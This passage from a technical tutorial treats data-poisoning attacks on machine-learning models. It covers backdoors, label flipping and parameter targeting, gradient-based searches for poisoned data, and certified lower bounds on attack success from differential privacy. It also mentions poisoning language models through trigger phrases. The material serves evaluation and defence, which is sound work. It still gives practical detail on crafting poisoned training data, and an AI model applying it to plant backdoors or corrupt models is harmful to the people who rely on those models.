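The correction works only if the clean loss covers inputs from the class under attack. On ordinary inputs of class +1 with features 0.5 and 1, the flipped-class model has an average loss of 0.012, compared with 0.22 for the clean model. A tester who had only those inputs would conclude that the attack had improved the model.

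Conversely, the label-flipping column does not reveal a backdoor. The clean and backdoored models both have a cost of 1.72, because the trigger weight is multiplied by zero on every ordinary input. The rescaled backdoor model is more confident in the correct answer when the trigger is absent. It therefore has the highest label-flipping cost of the four, 3.07, and a defender who measured only label flipping would pick it as the safest model.

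The rescaled model makes the same predictions as θ* on every input, and its backdoor is stronger. But its parameter-targeting cost is 10 and the clean model's is 8, so by this measure the rescaled model is further from the target.

Dividing each list of parameters by its length before measuring the distance fixes this problem for a linear classifier like this one. The cost is then 0 for both backdoored models, 0.55 for the clean model and 0.75 for the flipped-class model. The division removes differences of scale, but not those that come from reordering a neural network's hidden units.

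Costs in different columns can't be compared, because a loss and a squared distance have different units. In Ma and colleagues' experiment on 317 points, altering ten points left the expected cost at 0.49 for label targeting and 3.43 for parameter targeting. Each figure should be compared with the same cost for a model trained on clean data, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the parameter-targeting attack did worse.

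### How the threats differ

The table compares the attacks on four practical points. It lists label flipping twice, once for attacks on a few inputs and once for attacks on a whole class, because the two have little in common for a defender.

| | Backdoor | Label flipping, a few inputs | Label flipping, a whole class | Parameter targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone alter inputs at test time? | Yes, unless ordinary inputs contain the trigger | No | No | Only if θ* has a backdoor that needs it |
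| What does clean testing reveal? | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Low accuracy on that class | Whatever θ* does on clean inputs |
| Whom does it harm? | People whose inputs carry the trigger | The people behind those inputs | Everyone with an input in that class | Depends on θ* |
| What must the attacker know? | The trigger | The inputs, or very similar ones | What the class looks like | The architecture, and usually the training data |

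A backdoor attacker who controls the trigger also controls when the harm happens, so the model can behave well for months before it fails. The number of people affected depends on where the attacker puts the trigger. A sticker on one road sign affects every passing car that runs the backdoored model, while a phrase typed into one prompt affects one conversation. In a label-flipping attack, the errors begin as soon as the model is in use and continue until somebody notices.

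Harming more people can also take more poisoned data. In NIST's attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report that the number of poisoned items needed to attack a subpopulation is proportional to its size. In federated learning, attacks on the shared model's overall accuracy usually require control of a large percentage of the users.

The same taxonomy notes that standard metrics such as accuracy and precision usually expose an attack that degrades the whole model, though the defender finds out only after paying for the training. It describes attacks on a few chosen inputs as "notoriously challenging to defend against".

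A threat model should state separately whether the attacker knows the test inputs. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* lists this knowledge apart from knowledge of the training data and of the model, and notes that earlier work had not mentioned it explicitly. According to the survey, an attack built for particular test items shouldn't be expected to work on others, even from the same class. An evaluator who lets the attacker see the exact photograph the model will classify is therefore making a strong assumption. It is reasonable if the attacker will supply the photograph, but much less so if a stranger will take it.

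Parameter targeting usually requires the most knowledge of the model, because an attacker can't write down θ* without knowing what parameters the model has. Vassilev and colleagues say that subpopulation attacks need only minimal knowledge.

The threats also differ in how long they last. In federated learning, most backdoors fade if hostile users no longer take part regularly, though Vassilev's team reports that a backdoor lasts longer if the attacker puts it in the parameters the model uses least. A cost measured straight after the attack may therefore overstate the danger to people who use the model later.

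### When one goal serves another

Attackers can pursue one goal as a means to another. In the four-model example, θ* is a backdoored model, so an attacker who wants a backdoor could aim for those parameters. Hitting θ* exactly would give a backdoor cost of 0.088. An attacker who minimised the backdoor cost directly might end up at the rescaled model, with a cost of 0.010. Fixing the target in advance can make the search for poisoned data much easier, but it may rule out models with a lower backdoor cost.

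Ma and colleagues tried both a parameter-targeting and a label-targeting attack on their 317 points. They wanted a model that agreed with a set of labelled evaluation points. For the parameter-targeting attack, they fitted ordinary logistic regression to those points and used the resulting parameters, (2.60, 0), as θ*. The label-targeting attack minimised the loss on the evaluation points directly.

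Ordinary logistic regression, trained without privacy noise, gave parameters of (2.94, 0.01) on the label-targeting data and (2.21, 0.04) on the parameter-targeting data, compared with (1.86, 1.85) on the clean data. The label-targeting model predicts the same labels on the evaluation points as θ* does, but its larger parameters make it more confident, so its loss is lower. In this test, the label-targeting attack also ended slightly closer to θ* than the parameter-targeting attack did, with a parameter cost of 0.058 against 0.077, although reaching θ* was not its goal.

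The parameter-targeting attack minimised the expected cost for a learner that adds noise. It found a dataset with an expected cost of 1.08, compared with 2.12 for the obvious choice, the evaluation points themselves, which produce θ* exactly under ordinary training. The attack's data presumably made the trained parameters vary less from run to run, which more than made up for their being slightly off θ* on average.

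A backdoor can also serve as a label-flipping attack if ordinary inputs sometimes contain the trigger, such as a company's name. For those inputs, T(x) equals x, so the backdoor and label-flipping formulas give the same value. An attacker who wants a model to mislead users who mention that company could describe the goal either way. With the label-flipping description, the evaluator samples real inputs that mention the company instead of pasting its name into unrelated ones.

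This overlap also makes defense harder. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that defenders cannot distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. A model that learned from honest data to associate a certain word with a certain label could have the same parameters as one that learned the association from an attacker.

Finally, poisoning can prepare for an attack on privacy rather than on predictions. Wang and Luan cite evidence that poisoning can make a model much more vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. An attacker with this aim might not need to change any predictions. None of the three costs measures vulnerability to membership inference, but the general problem still covers this aim, since C(θ) can be any number computed from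 the trained model, such as the share of records for which membership inference fails.

### An attacker who only wants a bad model

The three costs don't capture general degradation well, although it is a more common goal. Suppose the attacker wants the small classifier to be wrong as often as possible, and tests it on four ordinary inputs with features −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. The first two belong to class −1 and the others to class +1. The clean model, (2, 0, 0), gets all four right, and the reversed model, (−2, 0, 0), gets all four wrong. Both models have the same label-flipping cost, 0.97, when y* = +1.

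The two costs are equal because a single target label is correct for half the inputs, and each model has the same four losses in a different order. The best model under this cost always predicts +1 with high confidence, and it still gets half the inputs right. With ten equally common classes, a model that always predicts y* gets a tenth of the inputs right.

Label aversion separates the two models, with a cost of −0.22 for the clean one and −1.72 for the reversed one. In an even simpler experiment, Ma and colleagues used label aversion on 21 training points between −1 and 1, labeled by their sign. The attacker could move every point, and the attack made the positive and negative points swap sides of zero.

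Sosnin and colleagues count test errors instead, which gives 0 for the clean model and 4 for the reversed one. Each error counts once, so one very large mistake can't outweigh many ordinary ones, as it can when the score is a loss. An error count is harder for the attacker to optimise, because small changes to the parameters usually leave it unchanged and so don't show which direction to move them. An evaluator could let the attack minimise a loss and then report the error count.

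Sosnin's team also describes a special case called denial of service, in which the attacker tries to stop training from converging. The cost then measures how badly the model fits its own training data, so it can be computed without test inputs.

An attacker who only wants a bad model could also choose one as θ* and target its parameters. But any other bad model would satisfy this attacker too, so missing θ* wouldn't mean the attack had failed.

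### Other ways of sorting attacks

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* divides poisoning into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. Indiscriminate attacks aim to degrade the model generally, causing as many errors as possible on clean test items. Targeted attacks cause errors on a specific set of clean items, and backdoor attacks cause them on items with a trigger. Parameter targeting isn't among the three, which is reasonable for a list of harms, since users experience a model's predictions and not its parameters.

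The survey also distinguishes attacks by whether they affect specific inputs or any input, and by whether the attacker wants a particular wrong class or any wrong class. The three names don't clearly separate these distinctions. In the formulas, the first determines x₁ to xₘ, and the second determines whether the cost needs a y*. A targeted attack in the survey's sense might use label flipping or label aversion, so the word "targeted" in a paper isn't enough to identify which cost applies.

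Sosnin and colleagues use much the same three categories, but they require a targeted attack to leave other predictions unaffected and a backdoor attack to leave performance on clean inputs unchanged. By this definition, a backdoor attack that produces the flipped-class model has failed. They also allow the attacker to change objective during training in response to how the model is developing, in which case no single C describes the attack.

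*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* sorts attacks along seven dimensions, two of which have confusingly similar names. In this survey, the "attack objective" is what the attacker alters, which may be labels, inputs or both. The "attack goal" is what the attacker wants, which may be an untargeted, targeted or backdoor attack.

Sorting attacks by what the attacker alters helps anyone who inspects data decide whether to check the labels, the inputs or both. It is a poor guide to harm, because most backdoor attacks alter both inputs and labels, while FLIP installs a backdoor by altering labels alone. Nobody can work out what the attacker altered from the cost C, because C depends only on the trained parameters, and several different manipulations could have produced any of the poisoned models in the four-model example.

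Wang and Luan's classification is broader. It groups attacks by the direction of influence between data and models, and puts poisoning in the same class as harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety rules). Its advantage is that it shows how one attack can help another. For example, poisoning can make membership inference easier. However, a jailbreak doesn't change the parameters, so C(θ) is the same before and after it, and a class that includes both jailbreaks and poisoning is too broad to help in choosing a cost.

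NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers poisoning under four headings: availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. The first three describe what the attacker wants, while model poisoning describes what the attacker can change. As a result, the taxonomy's index lists model poisoning under both availability violations and integrity violations. (An availability violation stops people from using a system, and an integrity violation makes the system produce the predictions an attacker wants.)

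These computer security categories don't determine the cost either. Vassilev and colleagues classify two very different attacks under availability. In one, an attacker sends spam full of words from legitimate emails, so that the filter later rejects legitimate emails and becomes useless. In the other, an attacker imitates faulty sensor readings while an industrial plant's attack detector is being retrained, so that the detector later misses real attacks. Both have the formula of a label-flipping attack on a whole class. The spammer's inputs are legitimate emails with "spam" as y*, and the plant attacker's inputs are real attacks with "normal" as y*. A defender would need to watch for false alarms in the first case and missed attacks in the second.

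A draft successor with the same title, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is still organized by type of learning, stage of attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) announced the draft on November 9 and invited comments until December 18. The agency said the draft focuses on agentic systems, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. For such systems, y* may have to be a whole sequence of actions, as it was for the agents that ran a malicious command.

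### Questions for an evaluator

The name of an attack is a poor guide to its cost, because papers use the same names differently. It is safer to start from the harm and work towards the formula:

1. Would the harm show up in the model's predictions? If the worry is leaked training data or training that never converges, none of the three costs will do, and C has to measure that harm directly.
2. Does the harm need a trigger? If so, use the backdoor cost together with the clean loss. If ordinary inputs can contain the trigger, test on real inputs that do.
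3. Which ordinary inputs would get wrong predictions? For a few known inputs, use exactly those. For a class or group, use a sample that the attacker has not seen.
4. Which wrong answers would serve the attacker? One answer calls for label flipping, and a different answer for each input calls for label targeting. If any wrong answer will do, use label aversion or count errors.
5. What has to keep working for the attack to go unnoticed? Measure the loss on those inputs too, and make sure they are the ones the victim would actually test.
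6. Does anybody care about the parameters themselves? Usually nobody does. If the attack targets parameters as a means to something else, report the cost of the behaviour as well.
7. When would the harm happen? Score the model at that point, after any later training.

Vassilev and colleagues describe how, around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter so that it would let their later malicious emails through. The harm is a wrong prediction on emails the attackers would have sent anyway, so they need no trigger. They benefit only if the filter labels those emails "legitimate", which makes this a label-flipping attack with "legitimate" as y*. The test inputs should be new malicious emails of the kind these attackers send, because success on other people's spam doesn't help them. The clean loss should cover ordinary mail and other spam, since users would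 soon complain about a filter that let everything through. Because Google kept updating the filter with new emails, one measurement would not be enough.

The attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay is harder to write as a cost. Users taught Tay to make offensive statements, but they didn't need it to say a particular sentence or respond to a fixed set of questions. The cost would have to be something like the share of replies that a judge finds inoffensive, averaged over typical conversations. The evaluator would have to choose the judge and decide what counts as a typical conversation, and the measured cost could depend on those choices as much as on the model.

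## Finding how low the cost can be driven

Once an evaluator has chosen a cost, the next step is to look for the poisoned dataset that makes it as low as possible. On a small model with a convex loss, this search is practical. With the learner's objective written out, the bilevel problem is:

Outer level: choose D', within k changes of D, to minimise the average of C(θ̂)

Inner level: θ̂ = the θ that minimises Σⱼ ℓ(θ, zⱼ) + (c/2)‖θ‖² + b·θ

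Here zⱼ is item j of the poisoned dataset, c sets the penalty on large parameters, and b is random noise that some private learners add to their training objective. The outer level averages over b, which is zero for a learner that adds no noise.

The attacker first has to decide which k items to change. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pick 10 items out of 317, so trying each set once at a million training runs a second would take more than 70,000 years, and would test only one set of new values for each choice of items. The expected cost is also not generally convex in the data, even when training is a convex problem, so a search that only moves downhill can stop at a dataset whose cost is lower than its neighbours' but far above the minimum.

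Attacks that fix the target parameters θ* in advance, such as Suya's method and gradient cancelling, avoid the inner training problem. For other costs, the evaluator needs to know how a small change to one training item affects the trained model.

### The effect of moving one item

Let g be the gradient of the training objective with respect to θ. Training ends at a minimum, so g = 0 at θ̂. If the attacker moves item zᵢ slightly, g is no longer zero at the old parameters, and the parameters have to move until it is zero again:

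H · (change in θ̂) + (∂g/∂zᵢ) · (change in zᵢ) = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. Solving for the change in θ̂ gives

dθ̂/dzᵢ = −H⁻¹ (∂g/∂zᵢ)

This is the implicit function theorem, which gives the derivative of a solution without a formula for the solution itself. It requires a twice differentiable objective and an invertible H. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the cost:

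dC/dzᵢ = −(∂g/∂zᵢ)ᵀ H⁻¹ (dC/dθ)

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* traces the use of this technique in poisoning to a 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines.

In the lake example, the slope can be treated separately from the line's height if years are counted from 1950. For half the squared error, H is the sum of the squared years from −50 to 50, which is 85,850, and an extra frozen day in year x raises the slope by x/85,850. For the year 2000, that is 50/85,850, or about 0.00058, so raising the slope from −0.1 to zero takes about 172 extra days, as before. This answer is exact because the slope is a linear function of the counts. In most models, the gradient is accurate only for small changes, so the search takes many small steps and retrains after each one.

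For logistic regression, Ma and colleagues work out both matrices. With sⱼ = e^(yⱼ θ̂·xⱼ), which is large when the model classifies item j correctly and confidently,

H = cI + Σⱼ sⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ / (1 + sⱼ)²

∂g/∂xᵢ = sᵢ xᵢθ̂ᵀ / (1 + sᵢ)² − yᵢI / (1 + sᵢ)

I is the identity matrix. When sᵢ is very large, both terms of ∂g/∂xᵢ are close to zero, so moving that item slightly barely changes g.

### One factor for each goal

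Of H, ∂g/∂zᵢ and dC/dθ, only dC/dθ depends on the attacker's goal. The table gives its formula for each goal and its value at the clean classifier from the comparison of the three costs. That classifier has parameters (2, 0, 0), in the order feature weight, trigger weight, bias.

| Goal | dC/dθ | Value at (2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | (1/m) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(θ, (xᵢ + δ, y*)) | (0.62, −0.81, −0.81) |
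| Label flipping | (1/m) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(θ, (xᵢ, y*)) | (0.62, 0, −0.81) |
| Parameter targeting | θ − θ* | (0, −4, 0) |

A negative entry means that raising the corresponding parameter lowers the cost. The label-flipping attacker gains nothing from the trigger weight. The parameter-targeting attacker, whose target is (2, 4, 0), wants to change only that weight. For label aversion, the factor is minus the average gradient of the loss on the true labels.

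An evaluator can test every goal with the same code by changing one function. Multiplying H⁻¹ by dC/dθ takes the most computation, but the evaluator does it only once for each trained model, however many items the attacker may alter.

In the backdoor case, if no training item contains the trigger, the trigger weight doesn't affect the training loss. Without a penalty, H then has a row of zeros and cannot be inverted. A penalty fixes this by adding c to each diagonal entry of H.

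The gradient also gives no information about changes that can't be made gradually, such as flipping a class label or deleting an item. Ma and his co-authors allow additions and deletions in their threat model, but their attack alters only features and, in regression, numerical labels, so it searches only some of the changes their attacker could make.

### Choosing the items and averaging over noise

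Ma and colleagues choose the k items in one of two ways. *Shallow selection* computes the gradient for every item of the clean dataset and picks the k items with the largest gradients. This takes little computation, but it ranks items only by how much a first small change to each would affect the cost.

*Deep selection* first lets the attacker move every item, with a small penalty on the squared distance each one moves. It then picks the k items that moved furthest, and the actual attack changes only those. This takes longer but accounts for larger movements. But an item that is useful when all the others move too may be less useful when only k items can move. In the lake example with k = 1, both methods would pick 1900 or 2000, the two years with the most influence on the slope, but neither method is guaranteed to find the best set in general.

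The attack must also average over the noise. At each step, it draws fresh noise b, trains the model with it and follows the resulting gradient. A single gradient may point in a poor direction, but Ma and colleagues prove that, for their learners, these gradients average to the gradient of J. For shallow selection, where a single draw could produce a misleading ranking, they average over 1,000 draws. After every step, they move any item that has left the permitted range back into it.

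A simpler version of the attack sets the noise to zero, searches for poisoned data against the resulting ordinary learner, and then tests that data on the private one. Combining the two ways to select items with the two ways to handle noise gives four attacks. Deep selection against the real, noisy learner was generally the most effective.

### The experiment on 317 points

Ma and colleagues compare the goals most fully in an experiment on 317 random points in a disc. A diagonal line separates the two labels in the training data, and a vertical line separates them in the evaluation points. The learner is logistic regression with ε = 0.1 and c = 10, and the target for the parameter attack is again (2.6, 0). Each attack ran for 5,000 steps.

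| Goal | Expected cost, 10 items altered | Expected cost, all 317 altered |
|---|---|---|
| Label aversion | −0.60 | −1.79 |
| Label targeting | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Parameter targeting | 3.43 | 1.20 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that ten altered items, about 3% of the data, are not enough to reduce any of the costs significantly.

Fully poisoned data lowered the parameter-targeting cost from 1.99 to 0.08 for ordinary logistic regression without noise, whereas a cost of 1.20 remains for the private learner. Most of that remaining cost therefore seems to come from the noise, and a better search might not reduce it much.

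The paper also gives 1.08 for this last cost and doesn't explain the difference. The two figures may come from separate runs, since one averages 1,000 training runs and the other 2,000, and the attack is random. The difference of 0.12 is small compared with the fall from 3.43, but it would matter when comparing two attacks of similar strength.

None of the experiments includes a trigger, so the results don't show how low the backdoor cost would go. The same method would apply to a backdoor if the evaluation points carried a trigger.

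### A limit on the best attack

Gradient descent finds an attack but doesn't show how much better another attack could be. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, November 2026) addresses this problem for logistic regression with a penalty. The attacker adds a fixed number of points with preset labels and chooses their features, each between 0 and 1, to maximize the total loss on the clean training data. This is a label-aversion goal, with a sum instead of the average.

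The training problem has a single minimum, so the condition g = 0 can replace the inner level exactly, and the data and parameters become unknowns in one problem. Earlier work had already made this replacement. But the condition contains α, the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label of each item. If the item's loss is ln(1 + e^u), then α = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), an S-shaped curve that global solvers handle badly.

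The reformulation lets α be any number between 0 and 1 and relies on an inequality that holds for every such α and every u:

ln(1 + e^u) + α ln α + (1 − α) ln(1 − α) − αu ≥ 0

The left side is zero only when α is correct. If the left sides for all items must sum to at most zero, each must be zero, so every α is correct. Because g = 0, a penalty term can also replace the products αu, which leaves one convex inequality instead of many S-shaped equations. Substituting αx for the features x of each added point makes g = 0 linear. The only remaining nonconvex parts are products of two unknowns, each with known limits.

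A solver can replace those products with linear bounds and compute an upper limit on the loss that any attack could cause. It then splits the ranges of the unknowns into smaller pieces to lower that limit, while keeping track of the best attack found so far. If the limit equals the loss caused by that attack, the attack is optimal.

Costa and colleagues tested eight datasets at poisoning ratios from 5% to 20%. They first ran a quick local search from five starting points, on five random splits of each dataset. The search usually took less than a second, and it lowered average accuracy most on a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes, by up to 29 percentage points. On a spam dataset, a 5% ratio lowered accuracy by 26 points. Higher ratios barely lowered it further, although the clean loss kept rising, from about 908 to 998. On stock-market data, accuracy fell by at most about one point, but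 the clean model was right only 51% of the time.

The global search ran for an hour on each problem. The table compares the highest loss found with two upper bounds. The simple bound comes from a formula that needs no search, and the solver never improved on it when using the older formulation. The percentages show how far each bound lies above the highest loss found.

| Dataset and poisoning ratio | Highest loss found | Simple ceiling | Ceiling from the reformulation |
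|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 5% | 45.6 | 149.0 (227%) | 73.8 (62%) |
| Orange juice purchases, 5% | 150.4 | 233.6 (55%) | 180.4 (20%) |
| Spam, 5% | 913.0 | 1,004.4 (10%) | 967.4 (6%) |
| Banknotes, 20% | 268.1 | 342.4 (28%) | 337.1 (26%) |

Across all 32 combinations of dataset and ratio, the gaps ranged from 4.2% to 78.3% with the reformulation and from 4.2% to 227% without it. The improvement generally shrank as the attacker's budget grew. None of the 128 runs proved that an attack was optimal.

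For the breast cancer data, the best attack might cause 62% more loss than the one found, or no more. Results on the spam data at 20% suggest that the local searches may already be good. The quick search reached an average loss of about 998 over its five splits, and an hour of global search reached 998.7 on one of them. But both searches could have missed the same better attack, so their agreement doesn't prove that the local searches are good.

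The ceiling also applies only to the stated attacker. The added points were split evenly between the two labels, and an attacker who could choose the labels might do more damage. Sosnin and colleagues also seek a limit that holds for every attack within a budget, but their exact certification is for a learner that trains in a fixed series of steps.

### Why large networks need approximations

For a model with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, which is too many to invert at every step of an attack. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, describe the usual substitutes. Iterative solvers such as conjugate gradient never write H down, but need many passes through the network. Another method uses the series

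H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

and stops after a few terms. This is inaccurate in directions where the loss is nearly flat. If the second derivative in some direction is 0.01, the correct factor is 100, but the first ten terms add up to only about 9.6. The crudest approximation replaces H with the identity matrix, which gives a factor of 1. An attack based on it would greatly underestimate how far the data can move the model in that direction.

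Liao and colleagues instead use an approximation called KFAC, which ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's block of H from two small matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs two million numbers instead of a trillion. Even a perfect H⁻¹ would not make the gradient exact, because the derivation assumes that g = 0 and network training usually stops before it reaches a minimum.

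Differentiating through the training steps themselves avoids that assumption. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) points out that doing this naively takes terabytes of storage even for a small digit classifier. Their algorithm saves only a few of the intermediate models and recomputes the others as needed. For 10,000 training steps, it could store about 40 models at a time and use about as much computation as five training runs.

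The resulting gradients are exact, but for standard training procedures they were often infinite or useless for the search, because tiny changes to the data changed the final model erratically. Engstrom and colleagues had to redesign the training procedure so that the final model changed more smoothly with the data. An evaluator who does the same should check that the poisoned data also works against the learner people actually use.

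### When the search fails

The cost achieved by any poisoned dataset within the budget is an upper bound on the lowest possible cost. If a search ends with a high cost, a better search could still find a lower one, because the first may have picked the wrong items, stopped too early or followed a bad gradient.

A weak search for attacks can make a learner look more robust than it is, even when training is convex. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, Solla and Royset (2026) attacked a linear regression with 100 training items by changing the numbers it was trained to predict. The changes were about 3% of the size of the original values by their measure. On clean data, the average validation error was 8.48. The best of 2,000 random attacks raised it to 11.3, and an evaluator who saw only that result might have called the learner fairly robust. A gradient-based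 search raised the error to 17.0, three times as large an increase, and took 2.9 seconds, compared with 26.2 for the random attacks.

Deep networks have given the same false reassurance. In 2022, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* described it as unclear whether attacks on overall accuracy could seriously damage deep networks in practical settings. According to Engstrom and colleagues, the best earlier attack, Lu's gradient cancelling, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 92% to 91%. Their own search lowered it to 78% by changing 2.5% of the training data. (Lu and colleagues had reported much larger drops, but they allowed pixel values outside the normal range.)

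A failed attack is more informative if the same search is known to succeed in an easier setting. To check this, an evaluator can run the search on an undefended learner or raise k, the number of items the attacker may change, until it works. If it fails even when the attacker may change every item, the search may well be at fault, unless training noise or limits on the data explain the failure. Trying several starting points and more than one way of selecting items also helps. The result to report is the lowest cost any attempt reached.

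None of these checks rules out a stronger attack. Ma and colleagues compared the costs their attacks achieved with a theoretical lower bound, and the costs were above it in every experiment. They could not tell whether the attacks were too weak or the bound was too low for any attack to reach.

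## Proving that the cost cannot fall below a floor

To show that the attacker's cost cannot fall below a floor, an evaluator needs a proof that covers every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has thought of. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. Ma and colleagues derived one from differential privacy.

### From privacy to a floor

Differential privacy at level ε, as defined earlier, means that for any two datasets D and D' that differ in one item and any set S of models,

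P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D') ∈ S)

The probabilities are over the learner's noise. Because S can be any set of models, the proof can use one that matters to the attacker:

1. Pick a threshold a ≥ 0 and let S contain every model whose cost is above a. Privacy then gives P(C(M(D)) > a) ≤ e^ε · P(C(M(D')) > a).
2. Plot P(C > a) against a. For a cost that is never negative, the area under this curve equals the average cost. If the cost is 3 in half of all training runs and 0 in the rest, for example, the curve has height ½ from 0 to 3, and both the area and the average are 1.5.
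3. At every threshold, the clean curve is at most e^ε times as high as the poisoned one, so its area is at most e^ε times as large. Therefore J(D) ≤ e^ε J(D'), which is the same as J(D') ≥ e^(−ε) J(D).
4. An attacker who changes k items can be treated as making the changes one at a time. Each change multiplies the floor by e^(−ε).

The result is

J(D') ≥ e^(−kε) J(D)

The proof doesn't depend on what the altered items contain, so the floor holds whatever the attacker writes into them. The proof requires a cost that is never negative, which is true of the backdoor, label-flipping and parameter-targeting costs. For a cost that is never positive, such as label aversion, similar steps give J(D') ≥ e^(kε) J(D). With kε = 1, a label-aversion cost of −0.22 on clean data cannot fall below −0.60.

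The budget k must use the same unit of change as the definition of ε. If that definition counts a replacement as two changes, k replacements put 2kε in the exponent.

### Working out the floor

In the comparison of the three goals, the backdoor cost was 1.72 for the clean classifier and 0.22 for the flipped-class model. Suppose a private learner has an expected cost of 1.72 on clean data. The table gives the floor for several budgets.

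| Items changed | Floor at ε = 0.1 | Floor at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 0.086 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.00008 |
| 20 | 0.23 | below 0.00001 |
| 21 | 0.21 | below 0.00001 |

Only the product kε matters, so ten changes at ε = 0.1 give the same floor as one change at ε = 1. To bring the cost down to some target, the attacker needs at least

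k ≥ (1/ε) · ln(J(D) / target)

For a target of 0.22, the logarithm is about 2.06, so the attacker has to change at least 21 items at ε = 0.1, or at least 3 at ε = 1. An actual attack might need many more.

The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so ten poisoned items give the same floor in a dataset of a hundred as in one of a million. But if the attacker poisons a fixed share of the data, the floor soon becomes useless as the dataset grows. Poisoning 0.1% of a million items changes 1,000 of them, which at ε = 0.1 lowers the floor to e^(−100) times the clean cost. Even 250 poisoned documents, the number that made language models produce gibberish, would lower it to e^(−25) times the clean cost at the same ε.

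### What a floor above log 2 rules out

As in the attack on the ten patients, a model with two classes predicts y* on an input exactly when the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.693. At ε = 0.1, nine changes leave the floor just above this value, and a tenth brings it below. An attacker with nine changes therefore can't make the model predict y* on every scored input in every training run, because that would put the average loss below 0.693.

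The floor does not rule out any result weaker than complete success. For example, an attack with a loss of 0.1 in 99% of runs and 60.1 in the remaining 1% would succeed 99% of the time, and its expected cost would be 0.70, which the floor allows. Even an attack that always succeeds can have a cost just under ln 10, or about 2.3, when there are ten classes, because a model can predict y* while giving it a probability only slightly above 0.1.

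A cost based on the success rate gives a more useful guarantee. Let C be minus the share of scored inputs that get the prediction y*. This cost is never positive, so the second inequality applies, and the average attack success rate can rise by a factor of at most e^(kε). If a learner trained on clean data predicts y* on 2.3% of triggered inputs, ten changes at ε = 0.1 can raise that rate to at most 6.3%. For the same budget, the floor of 0.63 on the loss didn't rule out complete success. This guarantee also stops being useful at larger budgets, because the limit exceeds 100% from 38 changes onward.

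### When the privacy guarantee has an exception

Many learners, including most that add Gaussian noise, satisfy only a weaker definition called (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Since δ already stands for the trigger here, the formulas below write the second number as η:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D') ∈ S) + η

The extra η allows changes in rare outcomes that the factor e^ε alone would rule out. Suppose one training run in 100,000 on clean data produces a model with a cost of a million, which adds 10 to the expected cost. With η = 0.00001, changing one item could eliminate those runs and lower the expected cost by 10, whatever the value of ε.

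In the proof, η is added to the curve at every threshold a. If the cost has no maximum, the thresholds go on forever and the extra area is infinite. If the cost is never above some cap C̄, the extra area is at most ηC̄, and k changes give

J(D') ≥ e^(−kε) J(D) − ηC̄ · (1 − e^(−kε)) / (e^ε − 1)

or zero, if that is higher. In the example with ten changes at ε = 0.1, a cap of 5 and η = 0.00001 leave the floor at 0.63. With η = 0.0029, it drops to 0.55. The floor now also reaches zero at a finite budget, which is 82 changes for the smaller η and 27 for the larger. Under the stricter definition it never does.

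The squared distance and the loss −ln p have no maximum, so each needs a limit. One option is to limit the parameters, as Ma's team did in their wine experiment by restricting the parameter vector to a length of at most 2. If the attacker's target also has length 2, the two vectors are at most 4 apart, and the parameter-targeting cost is at most 8.

Another option is to cap the cost itself by replacing any value above C̄ with C̄. The capped cost is never higher than the original, so a floor for the capped cost is also a floor for the original. However, J(D) must also be computed with the cap, which may lower its value.

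Capping suits the two prediction costs better than parameter targeting. A loss of 5 means the model gives y* a probability of less than 1%, so a cap there loses little information. But the scale of a squared distance depends on the size of the model. If each of a million parameters is 0.1 away from its target, the cost is 5,000, and a floor proved with a cap of 5 would give almost no information about the distance.

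### Hostile users in federated learning

Xie and colleagues (2023) extend this floor to federated learning, where k is the number of hostile users and the privacy guarantee covers one user's entire data. The guarantee includes an η because the server adds Gaussian noise. Each round of training uses up some privacy, so ε covers all the rounds together.

They also prove an upper bound. The definition of privacy holds in both directions, so swapping the clean and poisoned datasets gives

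J(D') ≤ e^(kε) J(D) + ηC̄ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

or C̄, if that is lower. An attacker who wants a low cost has no reason to come near this limit. The same inequality is more useful with the clean loss in place of the attacker's cost, because it then limits how much damage k hostile users can do to ordinary predictions. With kε = 1 and a negligible η, they could raise a clean loss of 0.22 to at most 0.60.

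The main experiments used two classes per dataset. The last column of the table gives the privacy level at which Xie's team could certify predictions against the largest number of hostile users.

| Data | Users | Selected per round | η | Cap on the cost | Best ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0 and 1 | 200 | 20 | 0.0029 | 0.5 | 0.6298 |
| CIFAR-10, airplanes and birds | 200 | 40 | 0.0029 | 0.2 | 0.1451 |
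| Sent140, positive and negative tweets | 805 | 10 | 0.000001 | 1.4 | 0.2238 |

The caps on the two image datasets are surprisingly low. Both are under 0.693, so if the loss is the usual −ln p, no floor in those experiments could have ruled out even complete success by the log 2 test. The floors are also low when there are few attackers. On MNIST at ε = 0.6298, with four hostile users (2% of the total), the floor is only 0.039 even at the highest possible clean cost, 0.5.

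### Why stricter privacy can weaken certified predictions

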